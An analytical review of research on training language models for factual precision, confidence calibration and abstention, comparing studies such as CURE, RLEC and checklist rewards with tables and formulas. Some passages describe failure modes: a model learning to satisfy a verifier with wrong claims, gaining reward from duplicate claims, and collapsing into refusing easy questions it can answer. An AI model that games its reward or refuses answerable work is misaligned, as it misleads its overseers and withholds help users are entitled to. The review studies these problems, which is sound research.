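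The detail reward has a surprisingly large effect, given that at a = 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about .002 to the reward. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of this effect. The main model was trained with rewards for precision and relevance but none for detail. It made about 40 claims per answer instead of 46, with 5.5 more supported claims and 11.3 fewer unsupported ones.

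Rewards computed during training also appear to work better here than a fixed set of preferred answers. The researchers tested the fixed set by training the model on pairs of answers to the same question, teaching it to favour the more precise one. They kept the lengths of the two answers within about 10% of each other so that the model wouldn't just learn to write less. Precision reached 67.8%, but the win rate was only 37.8%. All of these results were judged by automatic verifiers and judges, not people, and a model may learn to make claims that a particular verifier accepts even when they are wrong. The researchers reduced that risk, but didn't remove it, by using different models as verifiers in training and testing.

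### Rewarding recall with a checklist

Relevance judges compare whole answers, so their verdicts don't identify which facts a model has left out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, reward the model for covering a checklist of claims. To build each checklist, they had the original model answer the question eight times, extracted the claims, and checked them against Wikipedia. They kept the supported claims and removed duplicates and minor points.

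During training, a program marks each item on the checklist as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it, or missing. The reward combines three scores:

- Checklist recall is the share of all items that are consistent.
- Checklist precision is the share of items that are consistent among those that the answer addresses.
- Truthfulness is the average score that a small model gives to every claim in the answer. The researchers trained this model on claims that Wikipedia had supported or refuted.

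Rewarding checklist recall discourages the model from becoming accurate by saying little. Off-topic facts don't count toward this recall. The truthfulness term discourages the model from covering the checklist but adding errors elsewhere. The full reward also includes a preference score for general quality and a penalty for excessive length.

The researchers varied the weights for Qwen2.5-14B. The recall figures below compare the number of correct claims with a target of 32 for LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, and 64 for LongFact, so they do not measure factual recall.

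| Reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | .661 | .435 | .614 | .685 | – |
| Checklist only | .678 | .424 | .729 | .672 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | .369 | .724 | .633 | .793 | 36.8% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | .681 | .552 | .776 | .704 | 94.6% |

Training the model with a reward for truthfulness alone nearly halved its recall on LongWiki. Li and colleagues describe this as a severe loss, but on LongFact the same model had slightly higher recall than the original. The model trained with the combined reward, which put half the weight on truthfulness and a quarter on each of two checklist scores, did better than the original on every measure in the table.

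A much simpler reward, precision plus the number of claims, comes fairly close to the checklist method. In a separate comparison, which started from a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, the simpler reward led to F1 scores of .610 on LongWiki and .685 on LongFact, compared with .651 and .692 for the checklist method. On a third set, Factory, the simpler reward was slightly ahead, .247 to .242. The checklist method had higher win rates, though, and after about 20 hours of preparation, its rewards took 127 seconds per training step to compute, compared with 1,056 for FActScore.

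The checklist contains only facts that the original model stated in one of its eight attempts. Training can therefore make the model state more of what it knows, but it gives no credit for anything else. Li and colleagues chose this to avoid encouraging the model to make claims beyond its knowledge.

### Training text that matches what the model knows

Developers can also influence which claims a model makes by choosing the text it learns to imitate. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that accurate text is not always the best choice. In its experiments, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B wrote biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms. These models have about 7 billion parameters each and are now long out of date.

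The researchers split training text, taken from either Wikipedia or the model's own answers, into atomic claims. One filter removed claims that the matching Wikipedia article didn't support. The other used a probe on the model's activations, which they treated as a measure of what the model "believes". A language model then merged the remaining claims into new training text, or substituted a refusal if none remained. For a fair comparison, each method kept the same number of claims per example, choosing those it scored highest.

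The results for Mistral 7B's biographies were:

| Training text | Precision | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Own answers, random claims | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own answers, filtered by Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own answers, filtered by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The probe gave higher precision than the Wikipedia filter for all three models on all three subjects, by 0.1 to 7.9 percentage points, even though its training text still contained more unsupported claims after filtering. The researchers suggest that text full of unfamiliar facts teaches a model to state things it doesn't know. In line with this, the probe usually helped most with subjects rarely mentioned online. "Belief" is a loose name for what the probe measures, because the researchers trained it on claims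 they had checked against documents about other people and subjects.

About half of the gain in precision came from writing shorter answers and refusing more often, since choosing claims at random also raised precision from 29.6% to 53.4%. The biographies also lost much of their detail. Multiplying precision by length gives roughly 19 correct claims per biography before training and 8 afterwards, not counting the 29% of requests the model refused.

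### How error penalties can silence a model

An ideal model abstains only when its chance of being correct is too low, but training can make a real model abstain on questions it can answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied this for short questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −λ for an error and 0 for abstaining.

Suppose λ = 4.5, so the threshold is about .82. The model loses about 3.1 points on average when it answers a question it gets right 25% of the time, and gains only 0.7 when it answers one it gets right 95% of the time. If hard questions are common, a model that answers everything loses points overall. A model with separate parameters for each question could learn to refuse the hard ones and answer the easy ones. But a neural network uses many of the same parameters for different questions, so training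 it to answer fewer hard questions can also make it answer fewer easy ones.

Once the model rarely answers, it has almost no way back. Let s be its probability of answering a question, and let v be the internal score that sets it, so that s = σ(v). Training changes v at a rate proportional to

$$s(1-s)\,\big[(1+\lambda)q - \lambda - \beta\,(v - v_0)\big] ,$$

where v₀ is the original score and β is again the weight of the KL charge. The first two terms in the bracket come from the reward, and the last should pull the model back towards its original behaviour. But s(1 − s) multiplies all of them. It is .25 when the model answers half the time and about .0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts, so the reward and the KL charge lose their force together. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops making errors, which looks like progress to anyone watching the training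 curve.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with λ = 4.5. In the training set, 80% of the questions were hard (the model got them right 15% to 35% of the time) and 20% were easy (it got them right at least 90% of the time). Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering 500 other easy questions fell from 1.000 to .008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer them, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. Removing the rewards for the hard questions prevented the collapse, which is strong evidence that those questions caused it.

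In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter version also stopped answering almost all questions within ten steps, and it recovered only after about 6,000 more. Its median probability of answering was then 1.0 but its average was only .65, so it still refused many easy questions.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, can also change the penalty without the developer noticing. It samples G answers to a question and subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward. The standard version then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If one sample answers and the rest refuse, the result is √(G − 1) for a correct answer and −√(G − 1) for a wrong one, whatever the penalty λ. When answers are this rare, a penalty of 4.5 acts like a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering drops from .82 to .50. The model then learns to answer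 questions that the developer wanted it to refuse. Chen and colleagues used a version of GRPO without this division.

The danger is probably smaller for long answers. Che and colleagues gave their models a single choice between answering and refusing, and chose the questions so that answering everything would lose points. Some other researchers have used λ = 1 without causing runaway refusals. A long answer involves many smaller choices, and the −1 that Liu and Wang give to irrelevant answers should discourage complete silence. Training could still reduce an answer to a few safe claims, however. Only 45.7% of the biography claims from Liu and Wang's original Llama 3.1 8B were correct, so at ε = 0.6 the average claim would lose about 0.14 points.

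The remedy that Che and colleagues propose is to make the model answer every question during training, attach a confidence c to each answer, and apply a threshold only when the model is in use. The reward for an answer with label z is

$$\alpha z + 1 - (z - c)^2 .$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which rewards a model for reporting its confidence accurately. Used alone, it could also reward the model for getting worse at hard questions. A model that correctly reports a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.79, while one that gives a certainly wrong answer and reports 0% scores a perfect 1. Setting α above 1 ensures that becoming more accurate always raises the expected score.

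With α = 2, the share of easy questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter version ended up answering 98% of them, with 94% accuracy. The confidence came from a probe on the model's activations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work as well with confidence the model states in words.

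## An experiment with both controls: the CURE study

CURE, a system Liu and Wang released in April 2026, uses both controls described so far. They trained models with six values of ε, the fixed penalty per claim, and filtered each model's claims at five values of τ. Most experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

### How CURE writes an answer

The model first reasons through all the claims it might make. For each one, it explains its confidence and rates it from 0 to 1. It then lists the claims with their confidences, wording each claim so that someone can check it on its own. In a separate step, a language model selects the claims whose confidence is strictly above τ and writes the final answer using only those. If no claim qualifies, it writes a brief statement of uncertainty.

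In the prompt they used to create training examples, Liu and Wang ask for 20 or more claims if possible and forbid leaving any out because of low confidence. One sample answer in the prompt, about the Haymarket Riot of 1886 in Chicago, gives a confidence of .4 to the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before the riot, and .95 to the claim that they killed several. A filter at .8 would drop the exact number and keep the vaguer version. Goren and colleagues make the same kind of substitution with extra model calls, whereas a filter can make it only when the model happens to write both versions.

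### Four stages of training

The first stage teaches the format by example. Liu and Wang took 3,000 questions from Chen and colleagues, sampled five answers to each, and kept the longest one in the right format. A language model then revised the confidence scores to match labels of each claim's correctness. Correct claims got a score above .8, uncertain ones about .5, and incorrect ones close to 0. The language model also rewrote the reasons for each score in the first person but did not change the claims. This produced 2,987 examples for Llama.

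The model therefore learns from expressions of doubt written with knowledge of the labels, which can be wrong. The revision prompt includes a worked example about lithium-ion batteries in which two true statements are labeled incorrect: that lithium ions move from the cathode to the anode during charging, and that they move back when the battery is in use. The revised text lowers their confidences to .1 and .05 and adds that the writer finds the directions "easy to confuse". An example like this teaches a model to give low confidence to claims it gets right. One example doesn't show how common such errors are, but three of the four stages depend on correctness labels.

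The second stage uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for well-formed claims, as measured by the checks for relevance, verifiability and faithfulness described in the previous section. All three scores rose on FactBench, a set of questions from real users, and relevance rose most. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B.

The third stage trains the confidences with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Liu and Wang sampled four answers to each of 4,000 questions and, for each question, used the answer with the worst Brier score as the rejected text.

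The last stage rewards correct claims using the sum of z − ε over all claims, where ε = 0.6 in the main experiment. A marker in the text separates each claim from the explanation of its confidence. Liu and Wang use this marker to mask the confidence text, so that the reward for correctness doesn't directly train the model to sound more confident. The mask can't completely isolate the confidence scores from this training, because the same weights produce both the claims and the scores.

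### Results for Llama 3.1 8B

Liu and Wang measured precision with VeriScore, which checks claims against search results. The finished model reached 84.4% on FactBench, 90.2% on LongFact and 65.9% on Biography. Its AUROC on the same three benchmarks was .667, .669 and .676. The table shows how results on two of the benchmarks changed from stage to stage.

| Model | LongFact precision | LongFact AUROC | Biography precision | Biography AUROC | Biography ECE |
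|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 74.5% | .591 | 45.7% | .691 | .124 |
| After supervised examples | 85.1% | .655 | 51.5% | .620 | .361 |
| After training for well-formed claims | 83.7% | .598 | 49.2% | .618 | .438 |
| After training the confidences | 89.8% | .656 | 64.7% | .688 | .195 |
| After training for correctness | 90.2% | .669 | 65.9% | .676 | .189 |

ε directly controls only the last stage, which raised precision less than half as much as the stage before it. The last stage added 0.4 points on LongFact, 1.2 on Biography and 1.9 on FactBench, while training the confidences in the previous stage had added 6.1, 15.5 and 4.4 points.

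On FactBench, AUROC rose from .541 for the original model to .667. It was .563 after the first stage, .605 after the second and .648 after the third, so the third stage added .043. Liu and Wang credit the third stage with the full rise from .563 to .648, which includes the second stage's gain.

On Biography, CURE's confidence scores have a slightly lower AUROC than the original model's (.676 against .691), and their calibration error and Brier score are worse. The original model's scores came from its token probabilities, which need no training. Liu and Wang suggest that the original model looks well calibrated because it is often wrong and gives uniformly low confidences. That could explain a low calibration error, but not an AUROC of .691, because uniform scores would have an AUROC of about .50.

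CURE's AUROC of about .67 is near the top of the range that Bouchard and colleagues found for the stated confidence of much larger models. Agreement between samples did at least as well in their tests, at .67 to .79, but it requires several extra answers. CURE gets its scores from one answer, although that answer is long.

### Results for Qwen3-4B

Liu and Wang repeated the training on Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. Its precision on FactBench rose from 53.2% to 80.4%, and AUROC rose on all three benchmarks:

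| Benchmark | CURE's precision | Original AUROC | CURE's AUROC | CURE's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 80.4% | .512 | .661 | .143 |
| LongFact | 70.2% | .542 | .625 | .201 |
| Biography | 24.6% | .513 | .672 | .256 |

This is better evidence that the training improves ranking than the Llama results are, because the original Qwen model could barely rank its claims. But three-quarters of the claims in the trained model's biographies still lacked support.

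### The comparison with Chen and colleagues

The abstract reports a gain in precision of up to 39.9% on Biography, or 18.8 percentage points. This is a relative gain over the model that Chen and colleagues trained from the same Llama. Liu and Wang copied that model's score of 47.1% from the earlier paper. However, the two groups got very different scores for the untrained Llama, even though both used VeriScore.

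| Model | Measured by | LongFact precision | Biography precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | Chen and colleagues | 60.0% | 25.9% |
| Chen and colleagues' model | Chen and colleagues | 79.4% | 47.1% |
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | Liu and Wang | 74.5% | 45.7% |
| CURE | Liu and Wang | 90.2% | 65.9% |

The original model scored 19.8 points higher on Biography in Liu and Wang's tests, so most of the 18.8-point lead could come from the difference in measurement. On Biography, CURE gained 20.2 points over its own baseline, and the earlier method gained 21.2 over its own. On LongFact, the gains were 15.7 and 19.4 points. But CURE removed a larger proportion of errors, 37% against 29% on Biography and 62% against 49% on LongFact. Because the two measures favor different methods, only a test of both models with the same verifier could settle which is better.

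The two FactBench scores may also come from prompts of different difficulty. *FactBench*, by Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, sorts its 1,000 prompts into easy, moderate and hard tiers. The earlier model's 77.1% is for the hard tier only, and Liu and Wang don't state which tiers they used for CURE's 84.4%. If they included easier prompts, the comparison would unfairly favor CURE.

### Whether the main results include filtering

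Liu and Wang give τ = 0.8 as their setting at use, but their main table doesn't state whether its precision figures come from filtered answers. If they do, the comparison is unfair, because nobody filtered the baselines. The other numbers in the paper allow a partial check. Expected calibration error can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and precision:

$$\text{ECE} \ge |\text{average } p - \text{precision}| .$$

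On Biography, Qwen's precision was .246. If all the measured claims had scored above .8, the calibration error would have been at least .8 − .246 = .554, but the paper reports .256. The Brier score gives a similar result for Llama on FactBench. With a precision of .844 and every confidence above .8, it could not exceed

$$.156 \times 1 + .844 \times .2^2 \approx .190 ,$$

and the reported value is .195.

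So the calibration figures must include claims that a threshold of .8 would remove. The precision figures may also cover all claims, which would make the comparison fair in this respect. Or they may cover only the claims that pass the threshold, with calibration measured before filtering.

Biography precision rose from 49.2% to 64.7% in the third stage, which is meant to change the confidences. This gives some reason to suspect filtering, since a filter would produce such a jump once false claims got lower confidences. However, confident false claims also worsen the Brier score, so training the model to avoid the worst-scoring answers may have taught it to make fewer false claims. The number of claims per answer before and after filtering would resolve this, but the results don't include it.

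### Why training both goals together worked poorly

A simpler method would train confidence and correctness at the same time. Liu and Wang tried this by adding a Brier term to the reward:

$$R = \sum_i \big[z_i + 1 - (z_i - p_i)^2 - \varepsilon\big] .$$

They used GRPO, the method from the previous section that compares several sampled answers to the same question. About 95% of the resulting confidences were above .9, whether or not the claims were correct, so a filter at .8 would remove very few claims.

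Liu and Wang give two reasons. First, as the model improves, correct claims increasingly outnumber false ones, so high confidence is usually rewarded. Second, GRPO gives each answer a single overall score. Because the answers make different claims, differences in score mostly reflect how many claims are correct, rather than how well the confidences match the claims' correctness.

The size of the second effect follows from the formula. Suppose a claim has probability q of being correct. A model that honestly reports p = q earns 1 + q² − ε on average, while one that always reports p = 1 earns 2q − ε. Honesty is therefore worth only

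$$(1 + q^2 - \varepsilon) - (2q - \varepsilon) = (1-q)^2 .$$

For a claim with a 90% chance of being correct, that is 0.01 points, while replacing a confident false claim with a confident correct one is worth 2 points. The reward favours honest confidence, but so slightly that the effect is easily lost in the noise between samples.

The formula can also reward false claims. At ε = 0.6, a claim that is certainly false earns 0.4 points if the model gives it a confidence of 0, so the model no longer has a reason to leave it out. This reward's failure doesn't show that every joint reward would fail. The alternative from Che and colleagues also adds correctness to a Brier score, but each of their short questions has only one answer, so the model can't earn more by adding claims.

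Liu and Wang tested several versions on FactBench, all starting from the model after the second stage. Some gave more weight to whichever label was rarer so that correct claims would not dominate. If a batch had 800 correct claims and 200 false ones, each false claim would count about three times as much as a correct one.

| Training after the second stage | Precision | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
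|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | .157 | .200 | .605 |
| Both goals, 4 samples per question | 82.2% | .181 | .198 | .608 |
| Both goals, 16 samples | 83.9% | .154 | .192 | .620 |
| Both goals, 16 samples, reweighted | 83.9% | .143 | .188 | .621 |
| Confidences only, with GRPO, 16 samples, reweighted | 78.5% | .136 | .197 | .602 |
| Confidences only, with DPO | 82.5% | .159 | .214 | .648 |
| Confidences with DPO, then correctness | 84.4% | .136 | .195 | .667 |

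Separating the two goals isn't enough by itself to raise AUROC, because GRPO left it unchanged even when training only the confidences. Switching to DPO raised AUROC to .648 but made the Brier score worse, so which confidences are better again depends on the measure.

The best version of joint training came within 0.5 points of CURE's precision and had a slightly better Brier score. It did worse than CURE mainly on AUROC (.621 against .667), which is the measure that matters for filtering.

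*LoVeC* uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to add a numerical confidence after each statement in a long answer, and reports better calibration on three sets of questions. The negative result in CURE therefore applies to its particular reward and training method, not to reinforcement learning in general.

### Thirty combinations of penalty and threshold

Liu and Wang mapped the frontier by training models with ε at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and filtering each model's claims with τ at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They plotted average precision on FactBench, LongFact and Biography against recall on FactRBench, a benchmark with a reference set of facts for each question. Each value of ε gives one curve, along which precision rises and recall falls as τ increases.

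According to Liu and Wang, ε = 0.6 gives the best curve overall, while ε = 1.0 makes the model too conservative and lowers recall. The second result is expected, since correct claims earn no reward at ε = 1.0.

The advantage of a penalty of 0.6 over lower penalties is more informative, because it suggests that training removes some errors the filter would miss. This is plausible because the scores have an AUROC of only about .67. However, the text gives no figures for the distance between the curves, and the study doesn't report how much results vary between training runs at the same ε.

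Thresholds up to ε would remove nothing from an ideal model's answer, so at ε = 0.8 all five thresholds would give the same result.

Qwen's results show that a trained model can fall far short of this ideal. With the standard penalty of 0.6, an ideal model's precision would be above 60% on every benchmark, but Qwen's was 24.6% on Biography. If this precision and the calibration error of 0.256 describe the same claims, the average confidence was at most 0.246 + 0.256 = 0.502. At least 16% of the claims must then have scored below 0.6, and a threshold below ε could still remove some of them.

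The first stage may be part of the reason, because its examples teach the model to list every claim it can think of, however doubtful. The last stage then penalises the model for doing so, but only over one pass through 4,000 questions. The penalty also depends on whether a claim is correct, not on its stated confidence, so nothing directly stops the model from making a claim and giving it a confidence of 0.3. This helps users, because low thresholds still work as a control, but developers can't treat ε as the lowest probability at which their model will make a claim.

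### Whether CURE dominates its baselines

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on both precision and recall and better on one of them. Liu and Wang report that CURE dominates both the original Llama and the model from Chen and colleagues in "all viable configurations". They don't define "viable", so it is unclear how many of the 30 settings the claim covers.

The precision and recall figures also come from different questions, and recall was not measured on the biographies. If a threshold deleted most of every biography but hardly touched the answers to FactRBench, average precision would rise because the biographies became more accurate, while measured recall would barely change. Averaged over the three benchmarks in the main table, CURE's precision is 80.2%, compared with 67.9% for the earlier model. About half of that lead comes from Biography.

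Liu and Wang also don't explain where the earlier model's position on the recall axis came from. They leave out its calibration scores because its outputs were unavailable, but measuring recall on FactRBench requires those outputs too.

A fairer comparison would also filter the baselines' claims. The original Llama appears as a single point, even though its token probabilities could be used to rank its claims. Under the earlier simple model of normally distributed scores, keeping half of its correct biography claims would raise precision from 45.7% to about 64%, close to CURE's 65.9%. On LongFact, where Llama's AUROC was only .591, keeping half of the correct claims would raise precision to just 80%, and keeping one in ten would raise it to only about 84%. CURE's 90.2% on LongFact is much harder to explain by filtering alone. These are rough estimates, and the filtered baseline would lose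 recall, so CURE might still perform better on both benchmarks.

The systems also count claims differently. VeriScore extracts the baselines' claims from their prose, while CURE supplies its own list. A model that writes its own list can affect its score by how it divides statements. In the battery example from the revision prompt, claims 7 and 9 both state that lithium-ion batteries last 300 to 500 charge cycles, and both count as correct. During the last stage, a correct duplicate would earn another 0.4 points, and none of the three checks is designed to catch repetition. Liu and Wang could test for this by running VeriScore's extractor on CURE's final answers, so that every system's claims are extracted the same way.

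Finally, when a CURE output breaks the required format, Liu and Wang generate a new one up to three times, and they drop the question if every attempt fails. The baselines write ordinary prose, so they have no such format to break and get no extra attempts. The effect is probably small if few questions drop out. If CURE lost 5% of FactBench this way and would have had a precision of 60% on those questions, its overall precision would fall from 84.4% to about 83.2%. But Liu and Wang don't report how many questions they dropped, and the questions that break a model's format may well be hard for it.

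## Giving the model the threshold in the prompt

A filter removes claims after the model has written them. Another approach is to state the required confidence in the prompt and let the model decide what to assert. This needs no extra calls to split, score and rewrite the answer, and the model could write a vaguer statement where a filter would delete a precise one. We call the stated requirement the confidence target, t, to distinguish it from the filter's threshold, τ.

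Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed adding such a target to the questions in ordinary benchmarks. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). This is the error penalty λ from the section on training, worked out from the threshold, so answering pays exactly when the chance of being correct is above t. An error costs 1 point at t = .5, 3 at .75 and 9 at .9. (The paper gives 2 points for .75, but that is the penalty for a target of two-thirds.)

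Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers simply as right or wrong, so a guess can only help. A hidden penalty would discourage guessing, but a cautious model would then do well on some tests and a bold one on others. If the prompt states the confidence threshold t, a single model can be the best at every threshold. They use the term "behavioral calibration" for a model that always gives the most useful response in which it is at least t confident. The model doesn't have to report its confidence as a number, and an examiner can test for behavioral calibration by comparing the model's accuracy and error rates at different thresholds.

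### Models that ignore the number

Models without special training often respond little to changes in t. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. At t = .75, adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from .5 to .9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The high abstention rate alone therefore does not show that the models were following the threshold.

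A model that follows its target should never decline a question at a low target and then answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, individual models broke this rule on up to 40% of questions. Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the models also did badly in a test where Moon showed them a candidate answer and its probability of being correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it exactly.

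Larger models do respond to the threshold. Moon cites a case study by Kalai's group in which four leading models abstained more as t rose, but at t = .75 and .9 all four scored below a model that always abstains. For long answers, the evidence is the test by Goren and colleagues described earlier, which covered only 36 biographies. Putting a target in the prompt produced no consistent trade-off with the two gpt-oss models tested. They also asked the models to revise finished answers to a stated confidence, and that didn't work either.

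### Why training on stated targets failed

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train this behaviour into Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For each mathematics problem they drew t at random between 0 and 1, stated the scoring rule in the prompt, and rewarded the model by that rule. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the trained model's refusal and error rates hardly depended on t. It refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty, and it still gave wrong answers at t = 1. Wu and colleagues concluded that training on so many targets at once was too noisy for the model to learn a coherent strategy.

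He and colleagues found a more specific cause in GRPO, which divides each answer's difference from its group's average reward by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that only two different rewards occur in a group, $r_H$ and a lower one, $r_L$, and that a share ρ of the answers gets the higher one. Then

$$\text{mean} = \rho\, r_H + (1-\rho)\, r_L , \qquad \text{standard deviation} = (r_H - r_L)\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)} .$$

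The higher reward exceeds the mean by $(1-\rho)(r_H - r_L)$, so the training signal for the better answers is

$$A_H = \frac{(1-\rho)(r_H - r_L)}{(r_H - r_L)\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}} ,$$

and for the worse answers it is $-\sqrt{\rho/(1-\rho)}$. The target affects only the gap $r_H - r_L$, which cancels.

For example, take a group of eight samples in which two answers are wrong and six are abstentions:

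| | t = .5 | t = .9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for an error | −1 | −9 |
| Error, after subtracting the mean | −0.75 | −6.75 |
| Abstention, after subtracting the mean | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Error, after also dividing | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| Abstention, after also dividing | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The model receives exactly the same correction at both targets, so it has no reason to treat them differently.

A group that contains correct answers, errors and abstentions still keeps some of the signal. With two correct answers, two errors and four abstentions, the signal for abstaining is 0 at t = .5 and 0.49 at t = .9. But He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training, while groups with only one outcome, from which the model learns nothing, came to dominate. Doubling the group size from 8 to 16 did not fix the problem.

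### Keeping the target in the reward

Their method, RLEC, still subtracts the mean but no longer divides by the standard deviation. Without that division, a few questions with high targets can outweigh the rest, because the penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1, from 9 at t = .9 to 99 at t = .99. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by $(1-t)^b$. The confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining stays the same, because every reward for a given question is scaled equally. At b = 1, the reward is 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for an error, the same as the z − ε that Liu and Wang use for claims.

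With b fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish the targets early, but its abstention rate swung sharply. When b was fixed at 1, the model abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the target. He and colleagues therefore raise b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, which mainly preserves the model's ability to answer. Compared with keeping b at 0, this schedule raised accuracy on AIME from 16.3% to 19.8% when the model had to answer every question, but slightly lowered the overall score for deciding when to answer, from .222 to .214.

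Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 30,000 questions, half of them mathematics and half from a version of HotpotQA with some of the necessary paragraphs missing. Across eight benchmarks, raising the threshold t from .1 to .9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%. Per 100 questions, the model gave roughly 55 correct answers and 26 wrong ones at t = .1, and 41 correct and 10 wrong at t = .9.

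So the model clearly responds to the target, but at t = .9 it falls nine points short. An ideal model would exceed the target, because it would answer only when it had more than a 90% chance of being correct.

The shortfall is much larger for factual knowledge. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short questions about little-known facts, the model's accuracy fell short of the target by an average of .381 over ten targets from 0 to .9. Since those targets average only .45, the model must have been right on roughly 8% of the questions it answered. It would have scored higher by always abstaining. The same was true of a 30-billion-parameter version. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 4-billion-parameter model met every target, but it gets 92% of those problems right even when it has to answer all of them.

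A threshold in the prompt can give very fine control on suitable questions. He and colleagues varied t in steps of .01 on AIME problems. As t rose, abstention rose steadily, accuracy generally met the target, and errors fell much faster than correct answers. For comparison, they used a method called RLCR, which trains a model to report its confidence, and applied the threshold afterwards. The reported confidences were all multiples of .1, so moving the threshold between two adjacent multiples had no effect.

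Even so, RLEC was not consistently better than having the model report its confidence and then filtering. The reporting model had the higher overall score at 4 billion parameters (.235 against .214), but RLEC scored higher at 30 billion (.261 against .236). He and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

Two other studies had less success with stated targets. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B at three targets and tested it at two others. They found no consistent gain from making the reward depend on the target. This is weak evidence against RLEC, because each training run used only 504 questions and the reward was the b = 1 version, which He and colleagues also found hard to learn from. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to make decisions at stated targets. With two training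 targets, the model did not follow new ones consistently. With four, it answered less often as t rose, but it failed a test Moon had set in advance.

Terven and colleagues got better results by leaving the model unchanged and training a separate selector to judge its answers. With the selector, the model answered 30.9% of TriviaQA questions and got 14.5% of those wrong, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% with a filter based on the original model's calibrated confidence. On NQ-Open, the selector still scored lower than always abstaining.

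### One confidence for every threshold

After their first attempt failed, Wu and colleagues took t out of the prompt. The model reports a confidence p with its answer, and the system shows the answer only if p is at least t. At a given t, a shown answer scores z − t and a hidden one scores 0. The average over all targets from 0 to 1 is

$$\int_0^p (z-t)\,dt = pz - \frac{p^2}{2} = \tfrac12\big[\,z-(z-p)^2\,\big] .$$

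The training reward is twice this average, which equals correctness minus the squared error (the Brier score). If the model reports confidence p and its answer has probability q of being correct, the expected reward is 2pq − p². This is highest when p = q, where it equals q², so the reward favors both accurate confidence and more frequent correct answers. Users can then apply any threshold they choose to the same reported confidence.

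The model gets one reward per question, so it can't increase its reward by adding claims, as it could under the joint reward that failed in CURE.

On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, this training raised the AUROC of whole answers from .715 to .902 and cut the calibration error from .632 to .177. With ordinary training for correctness, the figures were .786 and .560. GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems, compared with 39.5% for the trained model, but its AUROC was only .706.

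The average above weights all thresholds equally. Wu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which produces a logarithmic reward that penalizes confident errors more heavily. That version had a lower AUROC (.854) but removed more errors for each correct answer it kept.

### Highlighting doubtful steps

Wu and colleagues then extended the method to each step of a solution. The model gives each step a confidence and a short explanation of any doubt. Deleting a step from a mathematical argument usually makes the rest impossible to follow, so their system keeps the whole solution and highlights every step whose confidence is below the user's threshold.

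The training data contained the correct final answers but no labels for individual steps. To calculate the reward, the researchers combined the step confidences into one confidence for the whole solution, using either their product or the lowest of them. Suppose the model gives each of ten steps a confidence of .8, but the solution is wrong. The product is only .11, so the reward does little to lower any step's confidence. The lowest is still .8, so the model has to lower at least one step's confidence a lot, ideally that of the step most likely to be wrong.

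GPT-5 judged the steps on BeyondAIME, with access to the correct final answers.

| Model | AUROC of steps | Calibration error | Correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B-Instruct | .617 | .456 | 55.8% |
| Trained with the product | .741 | .311 | 49.7% |
| Trained with the minimum | .788 | .258 | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .719 | .130 | 89.1% |
| o4-mini | .601 | .210 | 77.0% |

Training with the minimum gave the best ranking of all the models tested, including much larger ones. It didn't increase the share of correct steps, so the benefit is entirely in the confidence scores. Gemini's calibration error is lower mostly because it states high confidence almost everywhere and is usually right.

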